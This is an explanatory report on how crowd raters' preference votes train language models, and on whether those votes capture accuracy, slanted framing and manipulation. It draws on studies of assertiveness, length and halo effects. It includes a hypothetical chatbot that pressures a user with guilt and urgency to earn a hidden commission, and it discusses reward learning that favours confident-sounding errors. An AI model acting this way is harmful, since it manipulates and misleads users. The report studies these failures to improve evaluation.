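# How well crowd raters' preference feedback captures accuracy, framing and manipulation in text

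## What do crowd raters judge, and how do their judgements train a model?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. A model with only this training tends to continue a question rather than answer it. To turn it into an assistant, developers collect human judgements, most often by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Many of these people are crowd raters, who are either paid workers recruited online, without special training in the subject, or ordinary users who vote on the answers they receive. Developers also use these votes to compare finished models.

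A developer may want to use crowd raters' judgements to train a model to give answers that are true and free of slant and manipulation, as well as answers that people like. Whether this can work depends first on what a rater's choice records and how training uses it.

### One comparison, from the screen to the model

Suppose a user asks whether Somnel, an invented sleeping tablet, helps people sleep. In its only trial, the 200 people who took it fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average than people who took a placebo, and one in five of them felt drowsy the next morning. A rater sees the question and two answers. Answer A opens with "Yes" and puts the gain at forty minutes, while Answer B opens with "A little" and puts it at nine. The rater, who has never heard of Somnel, reads both and chooses A.

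The developer collects many thousands of records, each containing a question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI screened and instructed about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt (the request a user types). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

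Nobody can click on every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the clicks. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number r for each answer instead of a next word. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the clicks:

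P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.2, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the reward model's predicted probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. An unexpected click therefore shifts the scores more than an expected one.

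Then the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm alters the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It normally includes a brake. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted a penalty from each score:

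R = r − β log(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β sets how strongly drift counts against the score. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that the reward model has seen, because the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text are unreliable. It doesn't correct errors that the reward model learned from the raters. The click on A pushes the model very slightly towards answers like A, including its figure of forty minutes.

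### The choice carries no reason

The rater may have picked A because forty minutes sounded impressive, because "Yes" is a clearer opening than "A little", or because A was on the left. The stored row and its effect on the reward model are the same in each case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the score as representing whatever aspects of an answer the rater used. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

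The loss matters even when raters choose for good reasons. Imagine 100 comparisons in which accuracy decided every choice, and the accurate answer was also the longer one in 80. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would predict 80 of the 100 choices. That would look like a success, because the reward models that Ouyang's team tested predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data. Only the other 20 comparisons could reveal that the model relied on length, and a developer used to noisy data might overlook them.

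Some developers ask raters for reasons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had each rater justify their choice in one or two sentences for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. These notes help people audit the data, and developers can train other kinds of model on them, but the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for them.

Crowd raters can compare two answers ("A is better than B") or score each one ("A is a 4 out of 5"). Raters who compare don't need to agree on what a 4 means, but they judge each answer only relative to the other. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, and sometimes both are wrong. Raters could show this by giving both answers low scores, but not by choosing between them. When comparing, raters can also record how strongly they prefer an answer, from "slightly better"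 to "much better", though Lambert notes that developers have often reduced such scales to a win or loss before training the reward model.

Ratings also differ in what the rater judges. In an overall preference rating, the rater judges which answer is better, or how good one answer is, without singling out any property. In a property rating, the rater judges one named property, such as accuracy. Raters can give either kind of rating by comparing answers or by scoring a single answer. Ouyang and colleagues collected both kinds in their evaluations. Raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no labels, including one for whether it contained a "hallucination", meaning made-up information. The reward model, however, learned from the overall rankings.

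The meaning of "overall" then depends on the instructions and the rater. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness if these conflicted, but for the final evaluations they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same preference between two answers could therefore be right in one phase and wrong in the other. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that OpenAI's instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not specify whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own views.

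### Accuracy, framing and manipulation

Three versions of the Somnel answer show how much the properties differ in what a rater would need to know.

Accuracy is whether the factual claims in a text are true. The answer "In a trial of 200 people, Somnel users fell asleep forty minutes sooner on average, and one in five felt drowsy the next morning" is inaccurate because the trial found a difference of nine minutes. A rater can check this by looking up the trial, and NVIDIA encouraged its raters to search the internet for this purpose. Accuracy differs from faithfulness, which is whether a text correctly represents the source or request that the model received. A summary of a mistaken article can be faithful but inaccurate. The literature does not use the two words consistently. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score "accuracy" but defined it as the degree to which the original post contained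 the summary's statements, which is faithfulness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked raters separately about factual errors, regardless of the request, and about misrepresentation of what the request contained.

Framing is the choice of what to include, stress and name, and it can slant a text even when every claim is true. Consider this summary: "In a trial of 200 people, Somnel users fell asleep sooner on average, and four in five felt no drowsiness the next morning." It omits the size of the average effect, nine minutes, and mentions the side effect only by counting the people who didn't have it. A rater can't detect this by checking each sentence for accuracy. They have to compare the text with what the writer left out, so they need the trial results, or at least a fuller answer. They also need a standard for which omissions matter, since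 every short answer omits something. A workable standard is whether the missing fact would change a reasonable reader's conclusion, and here the nine minutes probably would.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "In a trial of 200 people, Somnel users fell asleep sooner. You can't go on like this, and your children notice when you're tired. Order tonight, before it sells out." The company running the chatbot earns a commission on each order and has not told the user. This is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often for an aim the person is not told. The answer uses guilt and urgency to persuade where it should use evidence. But a friend who knew that the pharmacy was almost out of stock might write something close to the final sentence in good faith. To label the answer correctly, a rater needs to know the aim behind it or its effect on readers, and the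 screen shows neither. One such effect would be that people place orders they would reject after a calm look at the trial.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions that a rater could answer from the text, such as whether the output contained violent content. Neither their list of properties nor the ten error types that Hosking and colleagues used includes slant or manipulation.

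### Agreement and validity

Developers usually check the quality of ratings by having several people judge the same item. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, is the simplest statistic and can flatter. Suppose two raters label 100 answers as accurate or inaccurate, each calls 90 of them accurate, and their labels match on 84. If each had handed out the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have matched on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

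kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, so 84% agreement is only slightly better than chance here.

When raters choose between two answers, chance agreement is nearer to one half. The InstructGPT labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement was 50%. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for the NVIDIA data, using a weighted kappa that penalises opposite verdicts far more than small differences in strength of preference. They calculated this after keeping only the three closest judgements of each item and removing items on which even those three differed widely, so agreement before this filtering was presumably lower.

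Agreement can also vary within a single study, depending on which property raters judge. Hosking and colleagues used a different chance-corrected statistic, Gwet's AC1, and measured agreement of 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors.

None of these statistics measures validity, which is whether a rating captures what it is meant to. For example, three raters might judge the accuracy of two claims. The first, that the naked eye can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, is false. The second, that Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to travel round the Sun, is true. If all three raters mark the first accurate and the second inaccurate, raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but every label is wrong. The raters share a popular belief about the wall and a sense that the Venus claim sounds absurd, so adding raters with the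 same background would produce the same labels.

Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier OpenAI study, labelers rated a model's summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor, because the labelers had a different notion of quality. Stiennon's team gave its labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves (73%). This is evidence that the ratings captured the researchers' own judgement, but weaker evidence that the summaries were good by other standards.

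The right way to test ratings therefore depends on what they are for. Coyne argues that agreement among raters is a sensible check when they report a fact or stand in for the developer, but a poor one when they represent a population whose views differ. For accuracy, a developer can also compare the ratings with an answer key. An answer key for framing or manipulation is much harder to write, because someone must first decide which omissions matter or find out how a text affects its readers.

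### Human preferences in training in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer rely on human choices by default for most of the training signal. For mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, they can reward a model automatically when its final answer matches the known one or its code passes a test. For other tasks, a language model can replace the human rater. This "LLM judge" compares answers or marks them against a checklist written for the prompt. In a textbook whose new edition appeared in September 2026, Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-generated preferences about as useful as human ones, while leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The laboratories do not publish what share of their training signal comes from human choices.

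Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA accept automatic checking where a verifiable answer exists, but they still paid human raters because many requests, such as one for an engaging story, have no such answer. They collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. More than half of the comparisons came from raters who were required to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, or fluency for languages other than English. Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data.

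A single model can also be trained with both methods. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1 with a stage that combined automatically checked problems with reward models for general preferences. Preference judgements, whether from humans or AI, are used for open-ended requests for advice, explanation and summary, which no program can check against an answer key. Answers to these requests also have the most room to slant information or pressure the reader.

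## How much does an overall preference rating depend on accuracy?

Raters who choose their own criteria may differ widely in how much they care about accuracy. To estimate how much accuracy affects overall scores, Hosking and colleagues collected two kinds of judgement on the same 900 texts. One group of crowd raters gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error: factual errors, misrepresentation of the request, self-contradiction, irrelevance, wrong format, repetition, poor grammar or spelling, harmful content, refusal of a reasonable request, and overstepping what a chatbot is or can do, for example by offering to make a phone call.

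Four language models from 2023 wrote most of the texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. The rest were existing texts of the same kinds written by people. Each text received four ratings from each group. Hosking and colleagues averaged the overall scores and took the majority verdict on each error.

### What the regression measured

They then fitted a linear regression, which predicts the overall score from the errors:

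score = b₀ − b₁ × (refusal) − b₂ × (factual error) − …

Each bracket is 1 if the text has that error and 0 if it doesn't. A weight such as b₂ is therefore the expected drop in the score when a text has a factual error and all other errors stay the same. With invented values of 3.8 for b₀, 1.5 for b₁ and 0.3 for b₂, a text without errors would score 3.8, a text with only a factual error 3.5, and a text with only a refusal 2.3.

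Hosking and colleagues used a Lasso regression. In its usual form, the Lasso chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/2n) × (sum of squared prediction errors) + α × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

Here n is the number of texts, and α was 0.01. The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so an error type that does little to improve the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero. Six of the ten types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentation of the request had much smaller ones.

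The four error types without a weight were also the rarest, and the Lasso almost guarantees that result. For an error unrelated to the others, it lowers the weight by α / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of texts with the error. If 0.5% of texts contain an error, its weight falls by 2 points, so the error would have to lower the rating by more than 2 points on a five-point scale to get any weight. The zeros therefore don't show that raters tolerate harmful content or bad grammar. For factual errors, which raters marked in about 6% of texts, the reduction is only about 0.2 points. Refusals were rarer, at about 2%, and their weight would have fallen by about 0.5 points, so the Lasso's penalty can't explain why refusal had the largest weight.

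Errors also occur together. A summary that gets a company's profit wrong is both inaccurate and unfaithful to the article, and the regression splits the penalty between the two labels, so accuracy may matter more than its own weight suggests. This effect was probably modest, because when Hosking and colleagues left out each error type in turn and refitted the regression, the other weights changed little.

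A more direct test is to plant errors in the answers. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 write answers with small factual errors (invented names, wrong numbers), with large ones, or in the faulty English of a language learner. They then checked and edited the answers by hand. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that human annotators sometimes favour correct grammar over truth.

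### Answers to the wrong question

Hosking and colleagues also mixed in texts that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the raters were paying attention. They also correctly marked these texts as irrelevant.

Raters also marked more factual errors in texts paired with the wrong request, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A true statement about gin is still true when the question is about bicycles. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a poor first impression and then expect further faults. Another possible explanation is that raters can't check a summary of one company's results against an article about something else, and may mark as wrong what they can't confirm. That wouldn't explain why raters also reported more self-contradictions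 in these texts, since a reader can look for those without a source.

### Assertiveness hides errors

In their second study, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and very knowledgeable, and to use either simple words or technical language. This produced 1,500 texts. Separate groups of crowd raters scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. Because a change of tone can also change how many errors a model makes, Hosking and colleagues labelled 300 texts for each error type themselves.

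The shares of texts with a factual error, leaving out refusals, were as follows:

| Instruction to the model | According to crowd raters | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The authors found about twice as many inaccurate texts in the assertive condition as in the cautious one, but crowd raters reported less than a third as many. The authors also found misrepresentation of the request more often in assertive texts than in cautious ones (19.3% against 14.6%), while crowd raters reported it less often (2.6% against 8.5%). Complexity did not significantly affect how many factual errors crowd raters reported.

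The authors' percentages are imprecise because they cover only 300 texts across five conditions, or about 60 per condition. At that size, 24.6% is about 14 texts and 12.5% is about 6, so a handful of different judgments would close the gap. The crowd raters' figures rest on more than 200 texts per condition, but nothing suggests that actual errors fell as steeply as the errors they reported. The authors also served as the "experts", so they knew the study's hypothesis, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, if the crowd raters' 4.3% were the true rate, the authors would have to be wrong about most of the errors they marked.

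Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores at 0.68, so a straight line through the assertiveness ratings accounts for 46% of the variation in quality scores. The correlation between complexity and overall scores was 0.53. The 0.68 doesn't measure the size of a bias, because raters were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and good answers tend to be persuasive. The cautious instruction also removed content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe in its assertive mode, but its cautious response was a disclaimer about knowing little of the subject, followed by a description of ordinary gin. Raters would be right to prefer the recipe. Hosking and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether assertiveness raises scores or good answers come across as assertive.

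The paper also tentatively suggests that RLHF may make models sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Command 52B, which Cohere tuned on preference scores by another method, sounded the least assertive for its quality. The two models also differ in size, training data and other ways, and two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere, so the comparison supports little more than a hypothesis.

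### Do raters miss errors or forgive them?

The small weight on accuracy could mean that raters see factual errors and don't much mind, or that they don't see them. The average penalty for an error is roughly

(chance that a rater notices it) × (penalty once noticed)

If raters took off 1.5 points for every error they noticed but noticed only one in five, the average penalty per error would be 0.3 points. Raters who noticed every error and took off 0.3 points for each would produce the same average. A developer would need to help the first group find errors and persuade the second group to care more about them.

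Missed errors look like the larger problem in Hosking's data. The regression used crowd raters' error labels, and by the paper's count such labels miss most factual errors. An error that nobody noticed can hardly have lowered anyone's score. The raters who gave overall scores also had little time to notice errors. They earned 30 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically took less than a minute and a half to read a request and two answers and score both.

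The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, which Hosking and colleagues used to test whether looking for errors changes a rater's opinion. These raters' scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's did. This may be partly because they wanted to be consistent, since it is awkward to mark three errors and then give a 5. But the result also fits the idea that people penalise errors more once they have looked for them.

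People penalise an answer heavily when they know it is wrong. In an experiment for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned whether a chatbot's answer was correct and then rated how willing they were to use the chatbot again. The average rating was 3.58 after a correct answer and 1.76 after an incorrect one. Participants were rating future use rather than choosing between two answers, but the gap is strong evidence that people care about accuracy.

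Raters can care about accuracy and still miss errors, though. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) had 12 participants compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. Ten of them named correctness as the main reason for their preferences. Yet the participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. Without knowing what share of all the ChatGPT answers they saw were incorrect, we can't tell whether errors attracted them.

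Raters' preferences may track accuracy better when they have the source material. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which annotators were given the relevant context and compared pairs of answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), they preferred the answer that an LLM judge had scored as more correct. The test had no comparison group without the context, so the effect of providing it is unknown.

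Hosking's raters could also use any criteria they liked, whereas many developers give stricter instructions. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, told annotators to rate factually correct answers above incorrect ones, to search the internet when unsure, and to count misleading or incomplete answers as less correct. Such instructions can make raters penalize the errors they notice more heavily, but it is doubtful that they help raters notice more errors. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, yet those raters reported errors in only 4.3% of texts, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

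### What preference datasets reward

Hosking and colleagues chose their ten errors in advance, so they couldn't discover a preference they hadn't thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its features from the data, in three steps.

First, they turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds this difference from only 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. These limits push each feature towards one recognisable kind of difference, such as one answer using lists and the other not.

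Next, Movva and colleagues give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and ask it to describe the difference. To check the description, they have another language model use it to label 300 other pairs. They keep the feature only if its activity correlates significantly with these labels.

Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices with a logistic regression:

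P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns the sum into a probability in the same way as the Bradley-Terry formula. They convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, at equal length. Some of the largest changes in the seven datasets, in percentage points, were these:

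| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold text (+19) | refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | concrete suggestions without ethical or social critique (+36) | prose instead of lists (−48); stress on sustainability (−34) |
| HH-RLHF | neutral tone without profanity (+14) | uncertainty or deflection (−14); engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
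| PRISM | an informative answer of several sentences (+44) | declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Reddit | concise, direct advice (+31) | a brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | a reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | coherent, fluent language (+43) | a short, minimal answer (−34) |

Each feature had its own regression, so the figures in a row can't be added together. For example, an answer with concrete suggestions probably also has more lists, so the figures for those two features may overlap.

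Voters on LMArena, a public website where visitors vote on answers from anonymous models, dislike refusals. Refusal also had a heavy weight in Hosking's regression, but Hosking counted only refusals of reasonable requests. Movva and colleagues looked at the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that models had correctly refused toxic requests, and that voters almost always chose the answer that complied. Annotators for HH-RLHF, by contrast, preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. "Overall preference" therefore does not mean the same thing for every group of raters.

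Accuracy is not among the features in the table because Movva and colleagues removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. They reasoned that correctness might dominate people's choices on those requests and that embeddings were unlikely to capture it. The method can therefore detect a preference for bold text but not for accuracy, so its results don't show that raters ignore accuracy.

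They do show how well features other than accuracy can predict raters' choices. Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model trained on the same data. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF figure may be lower partly because the features miss whether a response is correct for its particular prompt. Findeis and colleagues had earlier extracted preferences by asking a language model to propose principles to explain individual choices. Across five datasets, 43 of the top 50 features from Movva's method significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of 50 from the earlier method.

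Annotators for HH-RLHF marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, which is indirect evidence about accuracy because the uncertain answer is sometimes the accurate one. For example, if nobody knows whether Somnel works for people over 80, the accurate answer is "there is no evidence on that", not a confident "yes". Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether. PRISM's participants also tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering (−10). But they disliked definitive opinions too (−8), perhaps because they were often discussing contested subjects such as abortion and religion.

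### Votes on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Hosking's regression with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer work on votes mostly measures visible features of the answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyzes about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed arena, treats the resulting model ranking as a measure of preference, not of factual accuracy. Some recent analyses also use old answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM's data from late 2023. Participants had rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average, but length, formatting and refusal language predicted their ratings of answers at least as well as text measures of their stated priorities did.

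Chatbots that search the web and cite their sources offer a better test, because voters can check the citations. *Search Arena* (2025) contains over 12,000 votes on such answers. Voters favoured answers with more citations, whether or not the cited pages supported the claims. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant effect of news outlets' quality or political leaning on votes in conversations where both answers cited news. In a check of 100 Search Arena votes, experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

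By contrast, voters on SciArena, a platform for questions about the scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, according to *SciArena* (2025). A later analysis of SciArena votes, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found that each standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The platforms differ in both their questions and their voters, so it's unclear which difference made people attend to the sources. Still, the SciArena result suggests that overall preferences don't always give accuracy a small weight.

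How much accuracy can affect a rating also depends on what people ask. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations by hand and found factual claims in only 12 responses, because most people wanted recommendations, emotional support or a discussion of politics or morals. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot on the subject until it made something up.

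## Why does the judgement of one property affect the judgement of another?

In Hosking's experiments, crowd raters reported more factual errors in answers to the wrong question and fewer in answers with an assertive tone. Both results look like confounding, where a rating meant to measure one property is also affected by another. This can happen in at least three ways: raters may let their general impression of an answer affect every rating, infer properties they can't see from those they can, or find it too much trouble to check properly. To prevent confounding, a developer needs to know which of these is the cause.

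### The halo effect

The halo effect is the influence of a general impression on ratings of separate properties. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Thorndike (1920) examined army officers' ratings of men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. For one set of three raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his higher figures for one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, in which intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike considered such correlations "too high and too even". Intelligence may well go with leadership, but there is less reason for it to go with physique, so a judge who assessed each quality separately should produce both strong and weak correlations.

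This argument depends on a guess about how closely the qualities are related. An experiment can avoid the guess by changing the impression while keeping the property the same. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, filmed two interviews with one college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the films, but his accent was the same. The students could hear the accent, so a lack of information doesn't explain the result. They were also unaware that their liking of him had affected these ratings, and those who saw the cold interview believed instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

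Researchers can do something similar with text by changing only the author's name. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) presented judges with a text by the French writer Queneau and one by an AI model, first with the correct labels and then with the labels swapped. Comments on voice, word choice and fit to the genre mostly favoured whichever text was labelled "human". Comments on novelty still favoured Queneau's text after the swap, so the label didn't override every difference between the texts. The judges included language models as well as people, so this is weaker evidence about crowd raters.

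### Inference from cues

Often a rater can't observe the property at all. Someone who has never heard of Somnel can't see whether nine minutes is the right figure, but can see that an answer is long, fluent and full of numbers. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond described this situation in 1955 with the lens model, in which a judge infers a hidden property from visible cues. How well this works depends on how closely the cue follows the property and how heavily the judge relies on the cue. If a rating depends on accuracy only through a single cue, then

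corr(rating, accuracy) = corr(rating, cue) × corr(cue, accuracy)

Suppose that ratings correlate at 0.8 with length, that length correlates at 0.3 with accuracy, and that ratings are related to accuracy only through length. The ratings then correlate with accuracy at 0.24. If two raters both relied on length to this extent and their ratings had nothing else in common, their ratings would still correlate with each other at 0.64. A developer who checked only the agreement between raters would not see how weakly the ratings correlate with accuracy.

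A rater in a hurry can reasonably use length as a cue for how many facts an answer contains, if longer answers do contain more. This kind of inference fails when the cue doesn't match the property, for example because a model writes at length whether or not it has anything to report.

### The cost of checking

Raters can often check accuracy, but doing so takes time. Three minutes spent looking up a single claim would have been worth more than twice the fee one of Hosking's raters received for rating the whole pair of answers. A rater can save time by answering an easier question, such as whether the text sounds like the work of someone who knows the subject, and entering the result under "accuracy".

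Some properties take more work to judge than others. A rater notices bad spelling just by reading. Checking a figure requires a search, and judging the framing requires consulting the source as well. A rater may be unable to judge manipulation however much time they are paid to spend on it.

These explanations overlap. The cost of checking explains why a rater doesn't examine the property itself, and an impression or a cue then supplies the rating. They still lead to different expectations about what would happen if a developer changed the task:

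| Change to the task | Halo effect | Inference from cues | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer a friendlier opening | Ratings of all properties rise, even of those in plain view | Ratings rise only for properties that raters associate with friendliness | Ratings rise only for properties that are hard to check |
| Tell raters that longer answers are no more accurate | Little change | Length affects accuracy ratings less | Raters may switch to another shortcut |
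| Put the trial report beside the answer | Little change | Raters need cues less | Accuracy ratings improve if the report is quick to read |
| Pay for ten minutes instead of one | Little change | Little change if raters have no way to check | Accuracy ratings improve if they have one |

Effort doesn't easily explain Nisbett and Wilson's result, since hearing an accent takes none. The assertiveness result fits all three explanations, because people may like an assertive answer, take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and check less when nothing sounds doubtful.

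### A rating as a sum

A simple equation can hold all of these influences:

rating = a × (true property) + h × (general impression) + c × (visible cues) + error

The weights a, h and c can differ from one property to another. The halo effect increases h, inference from cues increases c, and difficulty in checking reduces a.

Consider ratings of accuracy and of balance (the absence of slanted framing), and suppose that the two properties are completely unrelated. Each rating has a weight of 0.6 on its own property, 0.6 on the general impression and none on other cues. The properties and the impression each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and the error has a variance of 0.28 and is independent for each rating. The variance of each rating is then

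0.6² + 0.6² + 0.28 = 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1

The impression an answer makes is the only thing the two ratings have in common, so they correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, even though the properties themselves are uncorrelated. An answer whose accuracy rating is one standard deviation above average is likely to be 0.6 standard deviations above average in both accuracy and how good an impression it makes. A developer who selects answers by this rating therefore selects for a good impression as strongly as for accuracy.

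Averaging over many raters removes their individual errors but keeps any impression they share, such as a liking for neat layout. The average is a better measure of accuracy than one rating, with a correlation of 0.71 instead of 0.6. But it also makes the two properties look more alike, because its variance falls to 0.72 and the correlation between the two properties' ratings rises to 0.36/0.72, or 0.5.

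The same correlation of 0.36 could arise without any halo. Suppose the impression has no weight, each rating has a weight of 0.85 on its own property, and accuracy and balance are actually correlated at 0.5. The ratings then correlate at 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.36. Someone who sees only the ratings can't tell which situation produced them.

### Length and perceived factuality in PRISM

Chen and colleagues looked for cues in the PRISM ratings, which cover 29,347 answers by 21 models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and one of the 1,396 participants rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues computed twelve features of each answer's text and fitted this regression:

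rating = conversation + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + model + position + error

The conversation term accounts for whatever the answers to one prompt have in common, such as a difficult question or a participant who rates generously. The model term accounts for how much people like a model's answers in general, and the position term accounts for any advantage from the order on the screen. Each β is measured in rating points per standard deviation of its feature, among answers to the same prompt.

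Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Relevance to the prompt had a weight of 3.69 points, lists and headings 1.93, and refusals and disclaimers −2.14. The median gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating in a conversation was 52 points, so a standard deviation of length corresponds to about a tenth of that gap. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, length still had a positive weight, but a smaller one of 1.84.

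Participants also rated how factual and informative their chosen answer was. Their ratings were 0.09 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation by which the answer was longer than its rivals. The corresponding value for informational density was 0.01. Chen and colleagues measured density by counting numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, ignoring capitals at the start of a sentence. Both associations are small, and only the one with length is clearly different from zero.

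The study can't show that people mistake length for truth, because nobody independently checked which answers were accurate. The density measure is a poor substitute for that check, since it counts "40 minutes" and "9 minutes" equally, regardless of which is correct. It is also a rate, so an answer twice as long with twice as many figures gets the same score. And since participants judged "factual and informative" as one item, some may have been correctly reporting that the longer answer told them more.

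Longer answers seemed more factual and seemed to cover more viewpoints, while lists and headings were associated with higher perceived helpfulness and creativity. The strongest correlate of perceived safety was coherence, meaning no cut-off endings or repetition. If a single overall impression explained every judgement, the same features should matter for every attribute, so these differences slightly favour inference from cues. However, when Chen and colleagues averaged the perceptions of each model's chosen answers, the scores for different attributes correlated at 0.92 on average across the 21 models. A halo effect would produce this, but so would better models tending to be better at most things.

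### What people say they value

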